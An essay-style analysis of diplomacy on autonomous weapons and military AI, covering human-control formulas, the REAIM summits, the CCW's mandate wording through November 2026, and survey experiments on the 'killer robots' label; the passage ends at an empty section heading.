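Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a valley for tanks after the morning's surveillance showed no civilians there. Forty minutes later, several families begin to cross the valley on foot, close to a column of tanks. Twenty minutes after that, the munition selects one of the tanks and dives. The commander chose the valley and the type of target, but nobody chose the particular tank or the time of the strike. The ICRC (2026) has this situation in mind when it warns that users cannot determine in advance "who or what will be struck".

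| Formula | Before launch | During the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as Article 36 explained it | The commander understands the weapon and the valley, and judges this attack lawful | Probably some way to intervene, because the information is ageing |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The commander's judgement suits this weapon and this setting | No fixed requirement |
| Good faith human judgement and care | The commander decides honestly and carefully | Continued care, but no stated need for a weapon that someone can stop |
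| December 2025 draft | A person assesses the law and sets limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes | The weapon keeps to its mission, and someone can deactivate it or it can neutralise itself |
| Chair's proposal in the final week | A person determines from the anticipated effects that the attack will be lawful | Disputed |
| Mindful human control | The operator deliberates and checks for civilians | The operator stays attentive |

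If the munition has a video link and the operator sees the families, the formulas make little difference. IHL already requires people to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. An American officer would have to reconsider the strike, just as an officer bound by meaningful human control would.

The formulas differ more if the munition has no link. Under the American formulas, the attack could still be acceptable if the judgement at two o'clock was sound and would probably remain sound for an hour in that sort of valley. The December draft could also allow it. Its wording on deactivation includes "and/or", so a munition that destroys itself after ninety minutes might satisfy the measure even though nobody could call it back at twenty to three. Article 36's explanation makes the attack harder to defend but does not rule it out, because Moyes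 wrote only that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for systems that operate over a longer time. Mindful control comes closest to ruling it out, since the operator could not see the families or do anything about them.

Under the wording that Ireland and Norway wanted, the answer would depend on whether the law required a new judgement when the families appeared. If it did, the commander would have needed a weapon that could receive an order to stop. A delegation could object that the commander did not know about the families and so had nothing to reassess. A supporter could reply that the commander's not knowing is the problem with sending a weapon away for an hour without any means of watching the valley.

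The choice of target also matters. In the final week the ICRC asked states to restore a restriction limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. A tank meets that test, but a civilian lorry carrying ammunition is a military target only because of its current use, and an hour later it may be carrying passengers. A commander who set the munition to search for lorries would fail the ICRC's test before launch, however good the video link was.

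## The case for the broader name "responsible military use"

The GGE's drafts deal with weapons that can choose and attack targets themselves. Armed forces also use AI to manage supplies, sift intelligence and suggest targets to commanders. Since 2023 some defence ministries and governments have preferred to treat all of this as one subject, the "responsible" military use of AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States unveiled its Political Declaration on the subject at the first one, in The Hague in February 2023.

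The vocabulary came from defence establishments. According to Vestner and François-Blouin in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the United States and NATO often referred to "responsible AI" before the REAIM summit, which introduced the term to a wider group of states.

### The American declaration

The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists ten measures, each beginning "States should". Among other things, governments should review whether their systems are lawful, have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", train users not to trust a machine blindly, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states say that they "will" implement these measures, make their commitment public and keep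 discussing the subject, but the declaration is not legally binding.

In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, a US Army adviser who did not work on it, explain its wording line by line. They insist that the term "military AI capabilities" is "not a euphemism" for autonomous weapons. The term also covers AI used for payroll, recruitment, promotions and intelligence.

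That range explains some odd-looking phrases. Under one measure, states should minimise only "unintended" bias, because an army might deliberately design its promotion software to favour air-defence specialists. Some form of the word "appropriate" appears in six of the ten measures, because a payroll program and a missile need very different safeguards. Steene and Jenks want stricter safeguards where failure could have worse consequences, but each government judges this for itself. Under the declaration, a state's own defence staff should be able to audit its systems, but Steene and Jenks stress that outsiders get no such right.

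On 1 November 2023 the United States announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The number reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China and Russia were absent from the list reproduced in DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*. By July 2026 the United States had suspended its work on the declaration, as Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports, even though like-minded states had shown considerable interest.

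### Three summits

The Hague summit produced a 25-point Call to Action that does not contain the word "weapon" (REAIM, 2023). Its endorsers promised to work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use military AI. The rest of the document mostly invites states to write national strategies, share good practice and support research.

The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Dutch foreign minister announced more than 60 endorsers in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), but *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives more than 50. Courthouse News reported that about twenty countries attended without signing.

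The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, adopted a Blueprint for Action. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporting states, including the United States. China was one of 30 participants that did not sign, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. The most specific pledge was to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

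The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China endorsed its Pathways to Action. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and an updated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45.

REAIM (2026) is more practical than the Call to Action. It invites states to keep audit trails, report incidents, limit systems to the uses they were tested for, and consider a risk assessment before deployment. It says AI that advises commanders "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It also asks states to anticipate artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, which might outpace their methods of checking systems. But it says nothing about nuclear weapons, which RSIS finds unsurprising because states that have them do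 not want conditions on how they deploy those weapons.

### From the summits to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than LAWS. A second resolution, in December 2025, arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) describes the exchanges as the second stage of a UN process.

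Both resolutions have the same title, which refers to "artificial intelligence in the military domain" and what it means for peace and security. The title covers the same broad subject as the summits but leaves out "responsible", so a government could vote for the resolutions without accepting that word.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchanges of 15 to 17 June 2026 as the first UN gathering of their kind. Most states there wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member. The United States stayed away. Russia attended but called the REAIM summits "destructive", describing them as an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions.

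### Why supporters prefer a broad name

A defence ministry can endorse "responsible use" without conceding that any of its weapons is suspect. The term "killer robots" is accusatory, and even "autonomous weapons" raises the question of which weapons a state would have to give up. Supporters of the broader name can cite The Hague, where the United States and China endorsed the same text within two days.

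They can also argue that the talks on autonomous weapons leave out much of what matters. Israel's Lavender system only recommended targets for a person to approve, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not have affected it. The REAIM texts address such software, at least in principle. After the June exchanges, the Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch centre for international law, reported growing recognition that decision-support systems raise urgent questions of their own. One of its researchers, Marta Bo, welcomed the broader conversation.

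RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) explains that the Netherlands and South Korea founded REAIM to go beyond the "narrower discussions" on lethal autonomous weapons. Supporters deny that this broader approach competes with the CCW, and endorsers of the American declaration promised to act "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere.

### What critics object to

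The phrase "responsible use" implies that militaries will use AI. In the Call to Action, governments recognised that failing to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage", and the same sentence warns that premature adoption could cause inadvertent harm. The second warning adds some balance, but both are about when to adopt AI, and neither allows for the possibility that an army should do without it for some purposes.

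A broad scope also makes it hard to prohibit anything. Many states in the GGE support a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). A text that covers both payroll software and missiles tends towards general advice about testing and training, because nobody would propose banning payroll software. The American declaration contains no prohibitions. In 2023, human rights experts complained that the Call to Action was not legally binding and did not address AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

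Critics suspect that governments offer talks on responsible military use as a substitute for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the origin of the first summit gives them some support. In 2021 the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to work on such a treaty. That motion led to the summit in The Hague, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit instead produced a voluntary text that does not mention autonomous weapons.

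A milder version of this objection is that too many forums divide diplomats' time. Bruun and colleagues note that the Secretary-General's 2025 report records a concern that initiatives outside the UN could fragment discussion of the subject and weaken more inclusive efforts.

### Did the broader name win more support?

| Text | States in support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
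| Call to Action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 47 | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Not invited |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | 167 | No | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 45 | No | No | Not invited |

At most about 60 states endorsed any one summit text, while Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 in 2026 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. Being ready to negotiate differs from endorsing a finished document, but these counts give no sign that the broader name was more popular. Its early advantage was that it attracted the United States and China.

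In December 2025 the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and a narrower one on autonomous weapons with 164 votes in favour. China, Poland and Türkiye abstained on the narrower resolution but supported the broader one, which Poland and Türkiye also co-sponsored. This fits the argument for the broader name, but the gain was only three votes, and Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi and the United States opposed both resolutions.

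The broader subject also drew fewer responses from states. When the Secretary-General asked for views on military AI, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 states that had made submissions on LAWS a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. A decade of arguing over definitions may have helped them develop those positions.

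### Did the support last?

The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. Its delegation said the new text risked leading to "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American vote on autonomous weapons shifted in the same way that year, so the less accusatory subject did not preserve American support.

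The American withdrawal is incomplete. Just Security writes that Washington has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a centre on AI and security in June 2026. Its director and ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) both said the United States was among the funders. The centre is drafting voluntary guidelines for "responsible industry behavior", so the term "responsible" is still in use even where American diplomats have withdrawn.

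China endorsed the first summit's text but not the second's, though its government had not changed. It voted for the UN resolution in December 2025, declined to endorse the third summit's text two months later, and attended the UN exchanges in June. Back in 2023, it had recommended working through the UN. The forum seems to have mattered more to China than the name, although rivalry with Washington may also have influenced its decisions.

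*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that other states hesitated in A Coruña partly because of tension between the United States and its European allies. Kenya nevertheless plans to host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

### Did it change anyone's position in the CCW?

Vestner and François-Blouin wondered in 2023 whether states that wanted to ban autonomous weapons, such as Austria and the Latin American countries, would take part in REAIM. Some did, including Austria, Chile, Ecuador and Panama, which are on Spain's list of endorsers for 2026.

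States could endorse "responsible use" and still seek a treaty. Of the 42 CCW parties that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, 22 later endorsed the Pathways to Action. Seven states proposed opening negotiations before the Review Conference of November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Four of them (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) also endorsed the Pathways.

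The broader text also did not bring its endorsers closer together. Governments can favour audit trails and still disagree about human control or a binding instrument. Pakistan and Türkiye both backed the Pathways to Action, but in the GGE that summer Pakistan argued for stronger wording on human control, while Türkiye opposed using the report as the basis for a binding instrument.

The United States wrote one of the main texts on responsible use, a 2023 declaration, but continued to resist binding rules in the CCW. The declaration asked for "appropriate care", and the wording the United States proposed to the GGE in March 2026 also used "care". If the broader process affected the American position at all, the effect may have been limited to vocabulary.

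The critics' fear of a substitute was therefore only partly justified. The Dutch government did respond to a request for treaty work by holding a summit, but a Dutch diplomat later chaired the GGE and drafted its rolling text. In 2026 supporters of a new UN process on military AI were also waiting to see what the Review Conference decided about LAWS before going further. It is harder to judge how much time and attention the summits take up. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" among delegations that already struggle to attend every working group.

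The United States skipped the UN exchanges on military AI but stayed in the CCW. Just Security says many military powers prefer the CCW because of its consensus rule, and suggests offering the United States and Russia the same safeguard in a new process on military AI. That might bring them back, but it would also give them the veto that treaty advocates have complained about in Geneva.

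## Whether words or interests held up agreement

State interests alone could explain the slow talks. Several states with advanced weapons programmes do not want new binding rules, and any one of them can block agreement because the talks run by consensus. On this view, disputes over "human control" or "protocol" only reflect that opposition, and the same governments would have resisted other terms just as much.

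The list of opponents has changed little. Human Rights Watch (2021) named India, Russia and the United States as the most notable opponents of a new treaty, all arguing that existing IHL was sufficient. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the same argument to the United States, Russia and Israel. Between the two reports, the GGE had changed its description of the weapons, its wording on the human role and its name for the outcome. Russia also told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw big advantages in these weapons (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*), and a government that expects to gain from a weapon has little reason to accept limits on it, whatever the weapon is called.

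Some of the obstruction was about procedure rather than autonomous weapons, so better terminology would not have prevented it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reports that in November 2023 Russia objected to the participation of observers, which pushed the parties' whole annual meeting into informal mode. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) reports that Russia blocked the rules of procedure a year later.

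Consensus also makes it easier to delete text than to keep it, because a sentence stays only if no delegation objects. WILPF reported that Belgium warned the GGE in March 2026 against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". After the September session, Panama regretted that the report had lost its practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

People who think names matter can accept all of this, because the United States and Russia are only two of the convention's 128 parties and other governments had less fixed positions. China, for example, had not said clearly in 2021 whether it thought existing law was adequate. An undecided government might support negotiations if it could defend the terms at home.

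The opponents also let a lot through. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that on the last day of the September 2026 session, American and Russian opposition still made diplomats doubt there would be any agreement. Yet the GGE adopted a report that night. One likely reason is that opponents need the talks to continue. If the CCW collapsed, other states could write a treaty elsewhere without them, and Russia told the preparatory meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive". Opponents who cannot block everything without endangering the talks have to choose which words to accept, and later meetings build on those words.

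If this reply is right, there should be episodes in which new wording came first and a government's position moved afterwards.

### The "human element", 2018 to 2019

In 2018 the GGE's agenda included the "human element" in the use of lethal force. The phrase let delegations discuss what people do in an attack without conceding that people must control the weapon. The group listed ten possible principles that August and added an eleventh, on "human-machine interaction", in 2019. Under the principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, but the principles do not require human control of the weapon.

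The United States and Russia accepted the principles but continued to resist the stronger term, "human control". Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reports that both objected to references to human control as a critical issue at the August 2019 session. The final meeting lasted until 03:08, according to *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019). The new wording had not changed the two governments' positions. "Human-machine interaction" was acceptable because it required so little of a government that opposed a standard of control.

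Two later developments support the reply better. In 2019 Russia objected to language about developing a "normative and operational framework", but by 2021 that phrase was in the GGE's mandate. A "framework" could be a treaty or a set of military procedures, so Russia had not given up much. When India welcomed the GGE's report in September 2026, it said that the new elements "build upon and concretize" the eleven principles. India had opposed a treaty in 2021 and still wanted more deliberation, but it could present the new text as a continuation of principles it had already accepted.

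### The failed mandate of 2021

By the autumn of 2021, at least twenty individual states and the Non-Aligned Movement were arguing in the GGE for new law. As a compromise, Portugal proposed a non-binding "compendium" of the existing law that applies to autonomous weapons, modelled on the Montreux Document, which did the same for private military companies. Portugal said the compendium would not prejudice a later treaty.

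The name did not bring the two sides together. Human Rights Watch reported that several opponents of a treaty "latched onto the proposal as a way forward". Austria answered that academics and civil society had already done the work, and the Philippines called the proposal a "distraction". The opponents already wanted a compendium, so they could welcome the proposal without changing their position.

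The Review Conference that December failed to agree on new rules, notably because Russia and the United States opposed them, according to Amnesty International UK's press release *Geneva*. The conference told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", in a mandate reproduced in United Nations (2022). This is the episode that most clearly supports the view that interests decided the matter. Supporters of a treaty had a majority and a fairly detailed proposal, but opponents had a veto, and it's hard to think of a word that would have changed the result.

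The mandate of November 2022 added only that the group should "intensify" its consideration of proposals. That year the United States and five allies (Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea) had proposed their own outcome, called "Principles and Good Practices".

### Two tiers and an "instrument", 2023

The two-tier approach predates 2023. By 2021, the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had both proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and regulating the rest.

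Under the two-tier approach, a state that would never ban all autonomous weapons could still agree to ban those that break existing law. Under the GGE's report of May 2023, which took roughly this form, states must not use systems that are incapable of complying with IHL, and should, when necessary, limit the targets, duration and area of others. Russia and the United States could accept this because they already regarded such uses as illegal. Later drafts kept both tiers, and in September 2026 France said the final report confirmed a "double approach" of prohibitions and regulations.

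The next mandate, in November 2023, made a bigger change by replacing the earlier phrase "possible measures" with "elements of an instrument". Reaching Critical Will dismissed it at the time as "another weak mandate", but it gave the GGE something to draft, and the chair used it to start his rolling text. In *Key comments on the current CCW GGE ‘rolling text’ on autonomous weapons*, Minor and Moyes (2025) acknowledged that states had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, but thought that work on a shared text could still build agreement on the rules.

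The wording clearly came before the number of states that declared themselves ready to negotiate on that text rose from 42 to more than 70. This makes 2023 the best episode for the reply that wording mattered, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of these states had probably wanted a treaty all along, and their declaration showed confidence in a particular draft rather than a change of mind. The war in Ukraine may have persuaded others. A researcher could separate the two groups by checking what each state said in 2021. Neither Russia nor the United States moved from opposing binding rules to supporting them.

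### The General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. In November 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and India against. A second resolution, in 2024, led to consultations in New York in 2025. The Geneva talks continued alongside the new forum. The GGE's chair briefed the New York consultations and said that his group had a three-year mandate for the first time, according to the Government of the Netherlands.

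On 29 October 2026, the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Some governments changed their votes, but not because of vocabulary. The United States supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and opposed those of 2025 and 2026. The later texts asked for more, but the United States also turned against the resolution on military AI in 2025, after a change of president. India voted no in 2023 and was not among the opponents in 2026, even though the resolution had become more demanding. The choice of forum may explain India's change better than the wording, since India warned in September 2026 against "parallel mandates" and the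 October resolution sent the work back to the CCW.

The word "instrument" probably helped keep the total high, because a government could vote for negotiations on an instrument without wanting a treaty. Fewer states supported binding rules than voted for the vaguer word. During the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) puts the campaign's worldwide count at 130, with only about a dozen states opposed. These totals are not strictly comparable, because the General Assembly has 193 members and the campaign assigns positions from statements.

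### Rival proposals for November 2026

The GGE's September report left the next mandate to the Review Conference, and delegations began arguing about it a few days later. Austria said that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Russia wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". India asked for enough time to "continue deliberations" and a space to compare how states apply the agreed elements at home. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but could accept a mix of legally and politically binding parts.

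The American delegation asked for talks lasting several years, with more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical issues, "[r]egardless of the words of a future mandate". This was a reasonable request from a government that thought the law still needed detailed work, but it would also have postponed any decision on a treaty.

The conference opened with four proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new, binding CCW protocol, and their plan gave the GGE 25 days in 2027 to negotiate a draft (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, also proposed a protocol but allowed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating an "instrument" that might or might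 not be binding, as Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters. The United States proposed a five-year mandate for talks towards a non-binding agreement and said it favoured "guidelines".

Russia had not publicly stated its position before the conference. A senior Western diplomat told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking.

### The last night in Geneva

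Most of the bargaining took place in private. The fullest public account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold sympathizes with the treaty's supporters and draws some details from informal conversations, but quotes the successive drafts.

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, which disrupted the week. Once delegations discussed the substance, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported finishing within a year. But by Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Delegations also disagreed about what a protocol would do. Under one draft, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

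The main wording then changed as follows:

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | negotiate | a "protocol" |
| Later that night | negotiate | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" |
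| Later still | negotiate | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

By two in the morning, the treaty's supporters had given up the word "protocol". Russia still objected, reportedly to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Both expressions then disappeared from the text.

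Three weeks earlier, the General Assembly had voted 163 to five for "negotiations on an instrument". In Geneva that night, Russia's objection was enough to remove similar wording. Some of the 163 governments might have hesitated in Geneva, because a resolution calling on the CCW to negotiate commits them to less than an actual mandate does. But a clear majority supported a protocol, so the consensus rule explains the failure to launch treaty negotiations better than any choice of words does.

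Words still affected what Russia could accept. According to Løvold, delegates murmured that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. If that was true, "elaborate" let the delegation accept two years of work on an instrument without exceeding its instructions. The apparent limit may also have been a tactic. Løvold reports that delegates suspected Russia of playing a "two-level game", using limits set at home as leverage abroad.

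Both opponents of a treaty had also accepted or used the word "elaborate" before. The 2021 mandate asked the GGE to "elaborate" possible measures, and in September 2026 the United States itself spoke of "the elaboration of an instrument".

The adopted mandate gives the GGE 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. According to Jurist, the group will recommend at the end whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

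### What the names for the outcome decided

Two of the names on offer, "guidelines" and "protocol", would each have settled the main dispute, which was whether existing law is enough. Guidelines are voluntary. The CCW uses protocols for binding rules, and its parties last adopted one in 2003. Neither side could accept the other's word without conceding the dispute.

The word "framework" was less clear. Since the 2021 mandate it had been a name for whatever the talks might produce, but the phrase "framework protocol", which lasted only a few hours, caused confusion. The CCW is already a framework convention with protocols beneath it, and nobody seemed to know where a "framework protocol" would fit.

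That left "instrument", whose constructive ambiguity had already made the 2023 mandate possible. The ambiguity was useful again because without it, the conference might have ended with no mandate, or with one for further discussion, which Austria and others had already rejected as pointless.

Press coverage immediately reflected the ambiguity. On the day the conference ended, Chronicle.lu ran a Reuters story under the headline *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), while Løvold's headline was that Russia and the United States had blocked legal rules. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it an "empty agreement".

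The 2026 mandate made some progress over earlier ones. The parties had asked for "possible measures" in 2021 and "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and in 2026 they asked for the instrument itself. Each change gave the GGE a more concrete task, and Russia and the United States let each one pass. This supports the claim that wording can shape a compromise even when the strongest opponents keep their positions. The mandate's verb did not advance in the same way, since the parties used the same one in 2026 as in 2021.

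Besides leaving the legal form open, the vague final text no longer mentions prohibitions, so a government could argue in 2027 that the instrument needs none. Supporters of a treaty can answer that the September report, which the new work follows, already contains some prohibitions, but they would not have had to make that argument under the earlier wording.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The states accepted one anyway. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. That may be harder than before November, because a government that has just agreed to two more years in Geneva will find it awkward to start a rival process. South Africa, which wants a negotiating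 mandate, and South Korea had warned in September against splitting the work between forums.

When the GGE makes its recommendation in 2028, the parties will have to choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding text. The United States or Russia can then object to "protocol" again, and one objection will still be enough to block agreement unless the parties change how they make decisions.

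## Whether the label changes public opinion

If the name "killer robots" works by rousing the public, people who hear it should object more strongly than people who hear "autonomous weapons". Researchers can test this by randomly splitting a sample in half and asking both halves the same question, using a different name for each. The result also matters for the campaign's appeal to the Martens clause, because opposition that depended on a frightening name would be weaker evidence of the public conscience.

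### Tests that changed the name

Charli Carpenter ran such a test in 2013, soon after the campaign's launch, on 1,000 Americans recruited through the polling company YouGov. Overall, 55% opposed letting machines make lethal targeting decisions, 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure, according to her post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013). In response to a second question, 53% supported a campaign to ban the weapons.

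Half the sample read a first question about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". The second question mentioned either the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". The answers barely differed, and Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva that the gap was within the margin of error. She was replying to critics who accused campaigners of scare tactics, and her result counts against that accusation. It also gives little support to the opposite worry, that a comic-book name makes people take the weapons less seriously.

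A survey with 500 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more, so Carpenter could easily have missed a smaller effect. Respondents also learned from the question that machines would decide whom to target, which may have alarmed them whatever the weapons were called.

A survey also can't show whether one name attracts more readers than another, because respondents read whatever question appears. Outside a survey, most people never read about autonomous weapons. Campaigners told Carpenter that the name was mainly meant to engage the media, and she thought it had worked. If a name doubled the number of people who read about these weapons without changing how any of them reacted, her experiment would still have found no effect.

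In a 2018 article, which they summarised on Good Authority, Kevin Young and Carpenter tested whether science fiction explained Americans' hostility to these weapons. Half of their 1,000 respondents first said which science fiction films and series they had seen, then gave their views on autonomous weapons. The other half answered in the reverse order. Neither this reminder of science fiction nor the name "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

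People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The study randomized only the order of the questions, and keen viewers may differ in other ways that affect their views on weapons. Young and Carpenter describe the 2013 result as an "earlier exploratory analysis", so the two publications may rest on the same data and probably should not count as independent tests.

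### Tests that changed the scenario

Most other experiments kept the name constant and changed the circumstances. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) repeated a version of Carpenter's question and found that 48% of respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Opposition was weaker among other respondents, whom he asked to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

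In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had led his respondents. All his scenarios favoured the weapons, and none described a machine that malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also distinguished public opinion from public conscience. People may approve of torture when a survey tells them it will stop a bomb, but this does not show that they have no moral objection to it. Her complaint about one-sided scenarios is fair, but Horowitz wanted to know whether opposition to the weapons was conditional, and a question without context cannot show that. Later evidence in *Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) partly supports both positions. Moral conviction was common among Americans, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

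*Algorithmic Aversion*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, found a larger shift in a June 2022 survey of 999 Americans. Respondents read about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents in Nigeria and chose between a remote-controlled drone and one that "decides which target to hit" by itself. With no further information, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. When the researchers said that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing it doubled. When they said that the remote-controlled drone was somewhat more likely to make this mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies that roughly six in ten respondents preferred the autonomous drone. Widening this gap in accuracy further had no significant additional effect.

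The likely reason is that people assume an autonomous drone is less accurate. In a separate sample of 300 Americans, respondents put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. But this assumption doesn't fully explain the preference, because people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone.

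The article's subtitle mentions "killer robots", but its respondents read about an "autonomous drone", so the experiment did not directly test the effect of the name. The results do suggest that a name could matter by changing how many mistakes people expect. "Killer robot" might make them expect more than a technical name would. A researcher could test this by asking for risk estimates under each name.

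Newer experiments have also focused on the weapon and its circumstances. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) studied opinion in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying the risk of misidentifying targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, the type of enemy had no significant effect, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on Americans that varied how much autonomy the machine had. An experiment registered for May 2026, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, set out to compare autonomous weapons with AI judges. The direct evidence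 on the name therefore still comes from Carpenter's work, which either predates the first UN meeting on the subject or may reuse data from before it.

### What the polls asked, and who paid

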